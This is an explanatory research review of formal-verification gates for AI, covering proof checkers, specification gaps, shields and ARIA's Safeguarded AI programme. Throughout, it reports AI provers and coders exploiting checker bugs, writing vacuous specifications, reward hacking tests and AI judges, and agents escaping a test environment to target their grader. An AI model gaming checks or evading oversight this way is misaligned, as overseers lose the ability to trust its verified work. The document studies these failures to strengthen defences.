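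The researchers tried this on PocketFlow, a small framework for building agents, with four types of action. Their policy lets the agent read files only in one folder, call only tools on an approved list and take only a limited number of steps. They proved that the framework will carry out only actions the policy permits, whatever sequence of actions the AI requests. An AI system wrote the specification and the proof, and the verifier needed 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path through the software.

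This doesn't contradict the impossibility results, because the framework checks each action when the AI requests it, as a run-time monitor does. It doesn't have to predict whether the AI will request a forbidden action.

A property is *boundary-enforceable* if it refers only to the requested action, its details, the resulting event and the state of the system. Such properties cover many serious harms, including sending a model's weights to an unapproved address, making irreversible payments, deleting files and tampering with monitoring software. The guarantee assumes that every effect passes through the menu of actions, so a flaw in the operating system could let effects bypass the menu. The menu also has to be narrow, because the proof guarantees almost nothing if one of the actions is "run any command".

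The method can't express harms that depend on what a message means. It can limit whom an agent emails and how often, but not whether the emails are true, deceptive or manipulative. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) makes a similar point about a rule against revealing personal information. Only a fallible judge can decide whether a message contains any, so a certificate for the rule holds only relative to that judge's decisions. Franco and Gershenson compare a person who follows a chatbot's advice to an interpreter that runs a program supplied as data. The person performs the harmful action, so no rule about the AI's own actions will prevent it.

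An optimizer behind such a boundary therefore has a strong incentive to act through the people it is allowed to talk to. This hardly matters for an agent that only sorts files, but it matters greatly for one that advises a government.

Even the boundary rules can fail without the automatic checks detecting it. In one test, the specification template had no field for the agent's main activity. When the AI that wrote the specification could see the agent's code, it left the nearest field empty. Every possible run then satisfied the rule about that field, and the specification passed all the automatic checks even though the activity went unmonitored.

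### Are proofs still too expensive?

For decades, the standard objection to formal verification was the labor it required. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) gives the usual example of seL4, an operating system kernel whose roughly 10,000 lines of code took about 20 person-years and more than 100,000 lines of proof to verify. Tegmark and Omohundro replied in 2023 by predicting that AI would soon find such proofs. On one set of theorems from the seL4 project, however, GPT-4 proved only 20%, although nearly 40% of them needed just one line of proof. In July 2026, *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* still attributed the scarcity of verified software to the need for people to write the proofs by hand.

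That objection is now largely out of date for software. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used AI agents to verify xv6, a teaching operating system whose kernel has 6,657 lines of code. The work took 102 days, including the time to develop the method. If both researchers worked on it every day, that is a little over half a person-year. The proof has about 1.6 million lines, or 240 per line of code, but nobody has to read them because a proof checker verifies them automatically. They found 11 bugs in xv6.

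The comparison with seL4 is rough, since the two projects proved different things. The xv6 theorem covers safety properties, such as that the kernel never crashes. It doesn't show that every program keeps making progress, or that one program can't leak data to another. These properties closely resemble the response and confidentiality rules that Pérez-Acle found harder than safety. The researchers also contributed a great deal, designing the overall approach and many of the intermediate specifications, and giving the agents instructions about three times as long as their paper.

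Smaller proofs are very cheap. *VERITAS* (2026) describes a system that attempted all 244 theorems in a benchmark for $1.44 with one language model and $2.25 with another, less than a cent per theorem in both cases. *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) reports program-verification problems that AI agents proved for under 50 cents each. In experiments on real software issues, Ma and colleagues found that asking for a fix with a machine-checked proof cost about the same as asking for the fix alone.

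*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) goes further and argues that verification now saves money, because without it people couldn't rely on work that AI produces so quickly. It also points out that, although AI has made proofs easier to produce, it has not by itself made them easier to trust. In the eBPF work, for example, Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in the program that checks users' proofs inside the kernel. The checker didn't check one kind of proof step at all, and they showed that a forged certificate could get an unsafe program accepted. Their replacement, which they proved correct, ran 1.3 times as fast as the original, but its users still have to trust the part of the kernel that specifies what each certificate must prove.

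## What happens when AI systems search against formal checkers?

AI systems that search for proofs and programs regularly produce work that a formal checker accepts and people reject. Usually the work does meet the specification, but the specification is too weak. Occasionally the cause is a *checker fault*, a flaw that makes the checker accept work that doesn't meet the specification. Cai and colleagues used one such bug to forge a certificate.

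Most of the evidence comes from mathematics and programming. Theorems in pure mathematics make no claims about the physical world, so they have no model gaps, which makes specification gaps and checker faults easier to see.

### Proofs of the wrong theorem

Mathematicians increasingly write theorems in Lean, a programming language in which a small program called the *kernel* checks every step of a proof. In November 2025 Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, produced a Lean proof for Problem 124 in an online list of more than a thousand problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Nguyễn (2025) told other Lean users about the result in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, and the mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that somebody first had to confirm that the formal statement was right.

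*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports that the AI system Aristotle found a trivial proof of a weaker statement than Erdős intended. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes the collection containing the formal statement, reports that the statement had an unintended extra assumption but that the proof didn't use it. Both accounts can be true, since a statement can have more than one flaw. Lean checked the proof correctly, and the failure was a specification gap, meaning that the formal statement didn't match the intended problem.

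It is easy to misstate a problem when formalizing it. The formal version of Erdős Problem 480 required m to be nonzero when it should have required n to be. Problem 728 was so vague that nobody was sure what Erdős meant. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that an AI proof settled one reading of it in January 2026. The next day, at a user's request, GPT-5.2 Pro extended the argument to the reading that people had by then agreed on.

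Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, measured how often an AI agent solved the wrong problem when run on the 700 Erdős problems still listed as open. The agent wrote its proofs in ordinary language and discarded most of them itself. Mathematicians gave a definite grade to 200 of the rest. They judged 137 wrong and 63 technically correct, but only 13 of the 63 answered the question Erdős had in mind. A perfect proof checker given the agent's interpretation of each problem would have accepted all 63, and 50 of those (79%) would have been false passes.

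In most cases the agent had picked a valid but unintended meaning of a technical term because nobody had given it the list's conventions. It wasn't looking for loopholes. The share of empty solutions is so high because of selection, since a proposer near the limit of its ability will succeed mostly where the specification is weak. Suppose 7% of the 700 statements are easy by mistake. If the agent solves all 49 of them but only 2% of the other 651, it produces 49 empty solutions and 13 real ones.

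Carefully reviewed formal statements lead to far fewer false passes. An audit of 100 statements from *Formal Conjectures* found 14 that misrepresented the original problem. Seven were at least as hard as the original, four were impossible to prove, and three were weaker. Only a proof of a weaker statement could be a false pass. The best AI system proved 68 of the 100, so at most three of its proofs, or about 4%, were false passes.

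People write the statements in *Formal Conjectures* before anyone has a proof. When OpenAI announced that the equations of fluid flow can break down under an outside force, its Lean proof used a statement already in the collection, with only minor technical changes, so OpenAI could not have written the statement to suit its proof. People could also write a gate's specification in advance, which would give it the same advantage.

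The maintainers also test their own statements by regularly running AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's proof-finding system, on the collection. The results they inspect mostly reveal errors in the statements, and they have fixed 291 errors in total. *h1* (2026) reports AI proofs of eight targets from the collection, two of which needed a corrected statement first. Whenever an AI system settles an open conjecture, a person rereads the statement to check that it expresses what was intended. A gate could copy this rule by sending unexpectedly good plans back for a review of the specification. The review would have to happen before the plan ran, whereas a mathematician who finds the mistake later loses only time.

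#### Assumptions that contradict each other

Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited five collections of Lean problems that researchers use to compare AI provers. Among roughly 10,000 statements, counting different versions of a collection separately, they found 398 defects that a computer could confirm. Some of the flawed statements were false. Others were vacuously true, meaning that their assumptions could never all hold. In one, N was supposed to be the smallest period of a repeating sequence, so the statement assumed that no smaller number was a period. But its definition of a period made zero a period of every sequence, so the assumptions contradicted each other and any conclusion would follow from them.

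A gate could fail in the same way. It approves any plan that is safe under every model in the set M. If the engineers' assumptions contradict each other, no model satisfies them all, so M is empty and every plan passes. Engineers can detect this by submitting an obviously dangerous plan and checking whether the gate refuses it.

Other defects made problems harder. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements that had been impossible to prove. Two AI provers had solved none of the originals, but one solved three of the corrected versions and the other solved two. In a gate, errors like these cause needless refusals, which are safe but make the system less useful.

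### Faults in proof checkers

Before version 4.20.0, a bug in a Lean command that suggests proof steps sometimes made the software report success although the kernel had never checked a complete proof. At least three solutions from DeepSeek-Prover-V2, an AI system trained by reinforcement learning to write Lean proofs, depended on this bug. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) notes that DeepSeek's researchers reported the bug.

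The prover did not have to recognise the bug to use it. Training rewards whatever the software accepts, so a trick that works once becomes more common. Ammanamanchi and colleagues conclude that provers trained this way "will find and exploit any verification loophole that increases reward". Three proofs are weak evidence for "any", but they show that a prover can exploit a loophole without being asked to.

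That bug was outside the kernel, but the kernel has had faults too. According to *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026), Lean 4.32.1 fixed a kernel bug that an OpenAI model had helped to find. Lean 4.34.0 then fixed three more faults, found when AI systems deliberately attacked the software. An OpenAI agent had used one of them to construct two different proofs of a contradiction. A proposer with such a proof could certify any plan.

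Some proofs also rely on more than the kernel. Lean lets a proof cite the result of running compiled code, which requires trusting the whole compiler. *h1* excluded such proofs, which removed 35 accepted proofs from nine runs of another prover. The kernel alone had not established those theorems, though they may well have been true.

*OEIS Open* (2026), a test of how many conjectures about integer sequences language models can prove, describes a stricter procedure using a tool called SafeVerify. The procedure keeps its own copy of the theorem, so an AI agent can't alter what it has to prove. It checks every step with a fresh copy of the kernel and permits only Lean's three standard axioms. The agent works in a separate container, because it might otherwise tamper with the checking software. People have to trust only the kernel, SafeVerify and the container's isolation. A second, independently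 written kernel would reduce the trust required, since a forged proof would have to pass both.

These defences would also work well for a gate on real-world plans. Every plan goes through the same checker, so fixing a fault in it protects all later decisions, whereas fixing a gap in one specification usually does nothing for the next.

### Verified programs that do very little

Verified programming is closer to the gate's task because an AI system submits code that will run and a proof that the code meets its specification. In most experiments, however, the AI system also writes the specification.

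*AlphaVerus* (Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck, 2024) gives an early example of a model exploiting a formal verifier. The researchers had a language model translate programs from Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, into Verus, a newer system that verifies programs written in Rust. Programs that passed the verifier became examples for the next round. The researchers normally filtered out suspicious programs, but in one experiment on 100 programs they removed the filters. The model soon produced a program containing a debugging statement that made the verifier assume something false, so that any program would pass. That program became an example, and before long nearly every new program used the same trick. The number of translations that passed without it stopped growing.

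This was a fault in the checker, since the experiment accepted files that switched the verifier off. When the researchers banned the statement that did this, the model moved on to rarer debugging features and trivial specifications, much as the idea of the nearest unblocked strategy would predict. This happened without any retraining, because the researchers only kept whatever passed and showed it to the model again.

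One filter attacked each new specification by trying to satisfy it with a trivial program, such as one that returns an empty array. The researchers discarded the translation if the attack succeeded. They ended up with 247 good translations and 579 examples of successful attacks.

Later work also encountered specifications that were too weak. *ExVerus* (2026) found that many tasks in a set of programs translated from Dafny to Verus had conditions that anything would satisfy, and kept only 67 tasks after filtering. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) reports one group of tasks separately because their specifications are weak enough to allow trivial solutions. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a model trained on the Dafny verifier's verdicts learned what the thesis calls "specification hacking", and the original problems had to be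 replaced with a harder, filtered set.

*SpecRL* (2026) explains why training pushes models toward empty specifications. A meaningful specification often fails verification at first and earns little or no reward, while an empty one passes and is rewarded. The model therefore learns to write empty specifications, and may take a long time to rediscover ones that are both useful and provable. *SpecRL* addresses this by giving empty specifications zero reward. This works for obviously empty specifications, but not for ones that merely leave something out.

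#### What "verified" meant in a 2026 test

In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) asked how meaningful a verifier's approval is. They rebuilt another group's system for writing verified Python programs, using Claude Opus 4.7, and ran it on three sets of programming problems. They then looked for a *postcondition*, a statement of what must be true of a program's result.

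| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs the verifier accepted | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Accepted programs with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.6% |
| Accepted programs with a postcondition that refers to the separate specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

About nine in ten accepted programs had no postcondition, so the verifier had established that they were well formed and would finish running, but not that they gave the right answer. The example in Claude's instructions had no postcondition either, so Claude didn't come up with the omission itself. Despite this large specification gap, most of the programs were correct, and on HumanEval 92.6% passed the basic tests. The model was trying to solve the problems. A proposer with other aims could have gotten almost any program past the verifier, as long as it was well formed and finished running.

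Vempaty and colleagues also built a system that rejects any program whose postconditions don't refer to the specification. This rules out some incorrect programs, but not those that satisfy an incomplete specification. Suppose a program should return the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only that the result not be negative. A program that returns 0 for the list [5, 3, 7] then passes, with a valid proof and a postcondition that refers to the specification.

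On one set of problems, 124 of the system's 1,080 fully verified programs (11.5%) failed hidden tests. On a harder set, 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) failed. Weak specifications probably explain many of these failures. Some may instead be model gaps, because the proofs covered Dafny programs but the tests ran their Rust translations. A few of the tests may also have been wrong.

On the harder set, 1,316 programs had a full proof and passed the tests, but only 535 (41%) also passed separate checks on the specification. Many correct programs therefore came with specifications that didn't properly capture the task. A stronger search for high scores could exploit these weak specifications, even though this system hadn't.

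These rates are too pessimistic for a gate whose specification people wrote and reviewed in advance. They are more relevant to the original Safeguarded AI plan, in which AI systems were to help draft specifications. They may also be too optimistic, because programming problems have short, precise descriptions, unlike a goal such as "avoid harm".

### Searching against tests

Tests check a program on a limited number of inputs, so a wrong program can pass if it works on those inputs. *Reward hacking* is the usual name for earning a score without doing the intended task. Often the test suite is the only formal statement of what a program should do, and then a wrong program that passes shows a gap in the specification.

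*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) measures how a stronger search affects a fixed check. It uses 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software issues with tests. For each task, AI models looked for a patch that passes the tests but behaves differently from the known correct one. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of the tasks, and the later Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 57.8%.

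The tests were identical both times, but at least 35% of the tasks had a flaw that only the stronger model could exploit. Testing the suite with the older model would not have revealed those flaws. Because the models were told to find wrong patches, the figures measure how much of the pass set a hostile proposer could use. That matters more for a gate on untrusted AI than how often the models would submit a wrong patch in ordinary work, which the figures don't measure.

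#### More attempts and more training

The false passes that Stroebl and colleagues studied limit what a weak model can gain from repeated attempts, and they may also have flaws that no test measures, such as ignoring coding conventions. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) studied false passes in mathematics, where an automatic check compares only the final answer and so accepts solutions that reach it by faulty reasoning. The gap between the automatic score and a human grader's score persisted no matter how many solutions the model sampled, and false passes were more common on harder problems.

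Training against a check does more damage than repeated sampling, because training changes the model. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models to satisfy lists of criteria, with another AI model as the judge. At regular intervals, a panel of stronger judges reviewed the criteria for which a model had newly gained credit. With a weak judge in training, the share of this new credit that the panel found undeserved rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. A stronger training judge reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

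An AI judge is much easier to fool than a proof checker, so those percentages don't apply to a gate that requires proofs. But the same pattern can occur without an AI judge. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) analyses training against any fixed, imperfect verifier. It derives conditions under which the verifier's reward rises while the true success rate falls, and shows this happening in a language model.

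Proving that a model has got worse at the real task is usually hard because nobody can compute the true score of each answer. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) avoids this problem by using an artificial task where a program can determine exactly whether each reason a model gives for its answer is relevant. The researchers trained some models on the exact score and others on a check that accepts too much. Training on the lenient check led to a lower true score in every repetition, and a second lenient check of a different design did even worse.

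Test designers now expect AI systems to exploit flaws in their tests. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) assumes that any submission may be hostile. One of its tasks is to write an interpreter for the Lua programming language. An interpreter that ignored errors would pass if every test program were supposed to run to the end, so some of the test programs have to stop with an error. The researchers also attacked their own tests during development. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends testing a verifier with many unusual inputs before training any model against it. Its examples include verifiers that accept a program's printed output as evidence that the program works.

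### Is a proof kernel harder to game?

In the interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025), Dalrymple argues that proofs largely solve the problem of reward hacking. He expects a trusted kernel's feedback to be "much harder for an AI system to 'reward hack'" because a proof must cover all cases, while tests cover only some.

He is right about untested cases. A program that has memorised the test answers can pass the tests, but no valid proof can show that it works on every input. The record so far also supports him: researchers have found a handful of faults in Lean, which its developers have fixed, whereas a strong model could cheat the tests on more than half of the tasks in the SWE-bench audit. These figures come from different tasks and kinds of attack, so they don't show how much harder a kernel is to game.

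A kernel fault is rare but much more serious than a missing test, which affects only one task, because a proof of a contradiction works for every task until someone repairs the kernel. Dalrymple was also discussing feedback for training future models, which would expose the kernel to far more searching than people have done.

The software around the kernel also needs protection, because even a perfect kernel is no help if the proposer can change the record of the kernel's verdict. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* discusses a July 2026 case in which AI agents escaped from a test environment, and notes that their first target was the program that graded them.

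Dalrymple's argument doesn't address whether the specification is right. The program that returns 0 instead of the largest number is "correct for all cases" according to its specification, and so are the 50 solutions that missed Erdős's meaning. Replacing tests with proofs prevents failures caused by checking too few inputs, but not those caused by specifying the wrong thing. Proofs therefore help most when a precise specification already exists, as Ma and colleagues found with real software issues.

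### Shields and learned simulators

The best evidence about model gaps comes from systems that control something, such as a robot or a game character. Mathematics and programming problems provide little evidence about these gaps.

Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues brought shields into reinforcement learning in 2018. They computed each shield from a formal safety rule and a simplified model of the agent's surroundings, and it blocked any action that could lead to a violation. Their simulated agents kept to the rules while they were still learning, when they would otherwise have tried dangerous actions. Later probabilistic shields block an action only if its risk is too high, which leaves the agent more freedom but allows some violations. The aircraft tests by Mehmood and colleagues had a similar result.

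This is good evidence that a gate can restrict a search when the gate's model is right. In such experiments, the designers usually control the simulator and can make the shield's model match it. When they do, the agent has no mismatch to find, however long it trains.

*No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of methods for judging robot behaviour, warns that developers usually measure a verifier's accuracy before anything has been optimized against it. Once a robot's policy trains against the verifier, the verifier overestimates the policy's improvement, and the earlier accuracy measurement no longer applies. The survey notes that researchers have studied this effect much more in language models than in robots.

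An agent trained in a learned world model can learn to exploit the model's errors and then fail in the real environment. In 2018, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a neural network to imitate a video game in which monsters throw fireballs, then trained an agent entirely inside the imitation. The agent found ways of moving that kept the monsters from firing and could even make fireballs vanish as they formed, but none of this worked in the real game. With the imitation at its most predictable, the agent survived there for an average of 2,086 time steps out of a maximum of 2,100. In the real game it lasted 193, slightly less than an agent that moved at random.

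Ha and Schmidhuber fixed this by making the imitation more random, so that tricks stopped working reliably. At the best setting, the agent scored 918 in the imitation and 1,092 in the real game. This supports the case for cautious world models, because the agent did better when its model included more uncertainty. But they found the best setting by trying each agent in the real game, where failure did no harm. When they added still more randomness, the real score fell to 753.

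## How far has the Safeguarded AI programme got, and why did it change course?

Games, programming tests and proof checkers are safe places to test a gate because failures there harm nobody. Dalrymple wanted Safeguarded AI to use a gate to check an AI controller's actions in a working industry, where the system would have to outperform existing methods. By November 2026, ARIA had reported no such system. It had cancelled both stages of the programme that would have built one and shifted its focus to verification tools and secure software.

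The programme has a budget of £59m and runs from mid-2024 to late 2027. It changed course less than halfway through.

### The original plan

Dalrymple divided the programme into three technical areas and aimed each at a claim that sceptics make about AI with safety guarantees.

| Technical area | Sceptical claim | Planned answer | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding | Nobody can formally specify what makes a system safe in the real world | A tool that lets experts who aren't mathematicians write models and specifications, with a proof checker for AI systems to use | Continues with more money and wider aims, under the name Tooling |
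| Machine learning | An AI system that provably meets such a specification couldn't compete economically | A trained controller for an important complex system, in simulation, with proved risk bounds and better results than uncertified controllers | Cancelled in November 2025 |
| Applications | Even if such systems existed, companies would buy ordinary AI | An organization that runs a gated system in production | Second phase cancelled in 2026, with new funding for cybersecurity |

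The programme was meant to end with a demonstration in at least one narrow domain. The gated system would outperform existing operations and cope better when things went wrong, and full deployment would be worth billions of pounds. Candidate domains included electricity grids, clinical trials, supply chains and the allocation of 5G radio channels.

Dalrymple wanted a domain that scientists already understood and could measure and predict. It also needed an existing controller for comparison, and versions of the problem ranging from almost trivial to beyond current methods. Ideally, the problem would be hard because "there's just a lot of moving parts". These conditions make sense for a first attempt, but they select the domains where model gaps are smallest, so a success would have shown little about gates for general-purpose AI.

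The machine-learning area was the most sensitive. ARIA planned to give £18m to a single non-profit and funded up to five teams for three and a half months to write full proposals. Dalrymple wanted the winner to work under tight security, because a method for making AI systems certifiably follow any specification would also help people whose specifications are harmful.

### From a demonstration to an agreement

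A gated grid controller would not make frontier AI much safer by itself, because developers could still release the same models without a gate. The larger hope was that a demonstration would change what governments and AI companies thought possible. Dalrymple wanted a scientific consensus that people could use frontier AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees, and that such systems could eventually defend humanity against rogue AI. Getting there had to take less than 15 years, and the systems had to yield more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI in the meantime. Rival powers might then agree to use powerful AI only behind gates. They could check each other's compliance on the programme's open platform, which would verify certificates from anyone's AI systems.

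An appendix to the 2024 thesis models this as a game between two players, who each choose gated or mainstream AI. Gated AI yields only a fraction α₀ of mainstream AI's value for the first T years, and full value afterwards. Future years count for less, at a discount of 5.33% a year, which was the US interest rate at the time. The share of the total value that a player keeps by using gates is then

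α = γᵀ + α₀(1 − γᵀ), where γ = 1/1.0533

The table applies this formula to the three situations that Dalrymple compared.

| Situation | Years of restriction (T) | Value in those years (α₀) | Total value kept (α) | Type of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How people saw gated AI in 2024 | 30 | 3% | 23% | Deadlock |
| How they might see it after a successful programme | 13 | 6% | 54% | Stag hunt |
| What Dalrymple expected the reality to be by then | 10 | 17% | 66% | Stag hunt |

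Suppose mainstream AI has a 50% chance of ending in a disaster that leaves nothing of value, which is the assumption Dalrymple is least confident in. If both players race, each wins half the time and can expect 25% to 50% of the maximum payoff, depending on how much the loser keeps. If only one races, it almost certainly wins and can expect about 50%.

At 23%, the players are in the deadlock, where racing is better than using gates whatever the other player does, so neither wants an agreement. At 54%, each player does best to use gates if the other does, but to race if the other races. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, after hunters who can catch a stag only together. An agreement can hold, but only if the players trust each other to keep it. Between these two percentages, with a restriction of very roughly 14 to 25 years, the players face a prisoner's dilemma, in which both would gain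 from an agreement but each would gain more by breaking it.

Nearly all the improvement comes from the shorter wait. If the restriction still lasted 30 years, doubling the interim value from 3% to 6% would raise the total only from 23% to 26%. The gate also has to work, because at 54%, racing would become the better choice again if the risk of disaster with gated AI exceeded about 7%.

The two-player model is useful for showing what the programme had to achieve, but it has too few players. An agreement between two governments does little about a powerful AI system that thousands of other people can already use.

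### The change of course

ARIA stopped the machine-learning area in November 2025, shortly before the deadline for full proposals. Dalrymple told ARIA in an interview that month that every frontier model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that many of the abilities the £18m would pay for would soon "come online" by default, and that he would probably have chosen none of the applicants. ARIA's chief technology officer responded to this by asking, "What if we just stop it right now?", and the chief executive agreed.

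Later events support the forecast about proofs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that its model Claude had proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and had found bugs that people had missed for years. But proof search was only part of what ARIA cancelled. The same area would have developed methods for training controllers that a verifier can certify, together with backup controllers. Proofs about software libraries don't show that the ability to train such controllers has also arrived by default.

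In 2026 ARIA cancelled the second phase of its work on cyber-physical applications, in which software controls physical equipment. That phase would have funded full gated systems. ARIA said it had wanted to demonstrate a much safer way of offering AI to customers than a general-purpose chat service. The plan had assumed that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, and ARIA concluded that this assumption had turned out to be wrong. Once customers can get powerful AI without a gate, a safer alternative has much less influence over how they use it.

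Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before its launch, succeeded him as director. The new thesis, which Ammann published in May 2026, moves the £18m to tooling. That is more than the £14.2m that ARIA had offered for the software platform and its interfaces in a 2025 call, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2025). Ammann writes that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow "has become less likely", so the programme will try to make society more resilient instead.

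ARIA changed its public description of the programme to match. In April 2025 it still said it would build a "gatekeeper" to understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. In November 2026 its stated goal was for fleets of AI agents to produce formally verified software, control systems and models.

### What the teams have produced

The programme's theorists are working on the languages in which people and AI systems would write world models, specifications and certificates. ARIA lists 22 projects in this work, including one on supermartingale certificates, the kind of proof that Žikelić and colleagues used for their controllers. Together, the projects are meant to produce a single dissertation-length definition of the languages, which Ammann still described as an aim in May 2026.

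Nine teams took part in the first phase of applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). ARIA has said the most about SAILS, a team that studies pharmaceutical supply chains and is led by the start-up HASH. The team interviewed more than 80 people who work in these supply chains, built a library and mathematical models of the processes involved, and identified the most promising uses for gated AI. It is now working with companies to build and test systems.

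That is useful groundwork for a world model, but it doesn't test a gate. Neither ARIA's account of the programme in November 2026 nor Ammann's thesis describes a gated autonomous controller from any team, or gives figures for how one performed against existing operations, how often its gate refused a plan, or how often an approved plan broke its specification. A team may have built a prototype that ARIA hasn't publicized. But the lack of a controller at this stage isn't surprising, because Dalrymple had designed the first phase for part-time work on requirements and hand-written models, before the programme's tools were ready.

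Ammann hasn't abandoned the idea. The 2026 thesis lists applications to attempt as the tools mature, including systems whose main controller, run-time monitor and backup would be certified as a whole. It leaves open whether ARIA will hold another funding call in 2027. The programme ends that year, so a team funded then would have only months to build and test a controller.

#### The cybersecurity projects

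The programme now spends its applications funding mainly on software security. In May 2026 ARIA offered £20m for three to six "blue teams", which would build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, and one independent "red team", which would attack it. By November ARIA was backing eight projects with £22m and still accepting proposals for more blue teams. The projects' aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices.

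The blue teams work in eight-week cycles:

1. For six weeks, a team builds a component and proves that it meets a stated specification under a stated threat model.
2. For one week, the red team tries to break the component, having watched the whole development.
3. In the last week, the blue team studies the results and chooses its next target with ARIA.

The call suggests a typical team will have two to four people and spend up to £200,000 on computing per cycle. If the schedule held, the first projects started in September 2026 and had completed one cycle by early December. ARIA has not yet announced results.

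### What the reasons for the change show

ARIA's reasons for changing course concern the pace of AI progress, the availability of powerful models and the prospects for an agreement. It did not report that it had tried a gate and found that it failed. We can therefore learn a good deal from its reasons about the programme's theory of change, but very little about whether a gate restricts a search.

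One of the bets in Dalrymple's 2022 plan was that checking would become feasible soon enough to matter, and the outcome is mixed. Checking software has become feasible faster than almost anyone expected, because the AI progress that upset the programme's schedule also made AI good at finding proofs. ARIA stopped its work on physical systems before the bet could be tested there. Dalrymple explained that the programme needed to have an effect sooner, and that feedback comes much faster in information technology. This is some evidence that gates for physical systems take a long time to set up, since each new domain needs its own model, specification and people who can audit both.

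The evidence on adoption is worse. A gate affects only the plans that pass through it, so the original strategy required nearly everyone with powerful AI to use one. Better verifiers would not remove that requirement. The sceptics' claim that companies would buy ordinary AI instead also remains untested, because ARIA cancelled the stage in which an organization would have had to choose between the two.

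The new strategy avoids the stag hunt because a water company that installs a verified firewall is safer whether or not its rivals or foreign governments do the same. Dalrymple's leading idea in November 2025 was a firewall of this kind for connections between power stations, water systems and control towers that have moved from dedicated wires to the internet. However, such protection does not limit what a powerful AI system's owner asks it to do.

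Some of the new work would still help a gate. Possible targets in the cybersecurity call include proof checkers and the software that runs AI models. Better versions of these would help protect the software a gate relies on, but wouldn't improve the specification or the world model.

### Verifying software and approving plans

Proofs about software are easier to obtain than proofs about plans because they need a much smaller world model. ARIA's call focuses on "pure cyber" attacks, which consist only of sending data to a computer. The code's possible behaviour is bounded, so in principle people can describe all of it. The call excludes attacks that trick employees, exploit badly configured systems, tamper with suppliers or measure a chip's physical emissions. ARIA estimates that pure cyber accounts for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks, so even perfect proofs would not prevent most of the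 cost.

HACMS, the best-known precedent, has the same limit. Between 2012 and 2017, this programme of the US defence research agency DARPA put formally verified flight software on vehicles including a manned helicopter, and expert attackers could not break it. This is strong evidence that verification can keep intruders out, but it doesn't show that a verifier could have judged whether a particular flight was a good idea. That judgement would have required a model of the weather, the terrain and the mission.

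A program also stays the same after the proof. People can spend weeks attacking it, repair it and then use it for years. A gate that checks plans has to judge a new one each time, and if it mistakenly approves an irreversible action, nobody can repair the plan afterwards.

The optimization pressure also comes from a different source. A proof about a fixed program can cover every input an attacker might use to make it misbehave, but a proposer searches for the plan itself and can exploit whatever the specification omits.

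This last difference shrinks when an AI system writes the program as well as the proof. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (Ammann, 2026) describes how a team used general-purpose AI to translate zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean. The team proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data. This theorem is not a complete specification, because a program that leaves every file unchanged would also satisfy it. The team was unlikely to get such a program because it started from a real library. A proposer that started from the theorem alone might well submit one, like the program that always returned an empty list.

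The red team in the cybersecurity projects is meant to find gaps like this one, as well as real attacks that a threat model omits. Its reports could show how often a determined search finds a harmful gap in work that has already passed a formal check, and research on gates badly needs that record. But the red team will be attacking software that its developers intended to be secure. To learn how well a gate works against an untrusted proposer, ARIA would also need a team that tries to get deliberately flawed software through the proof checker.
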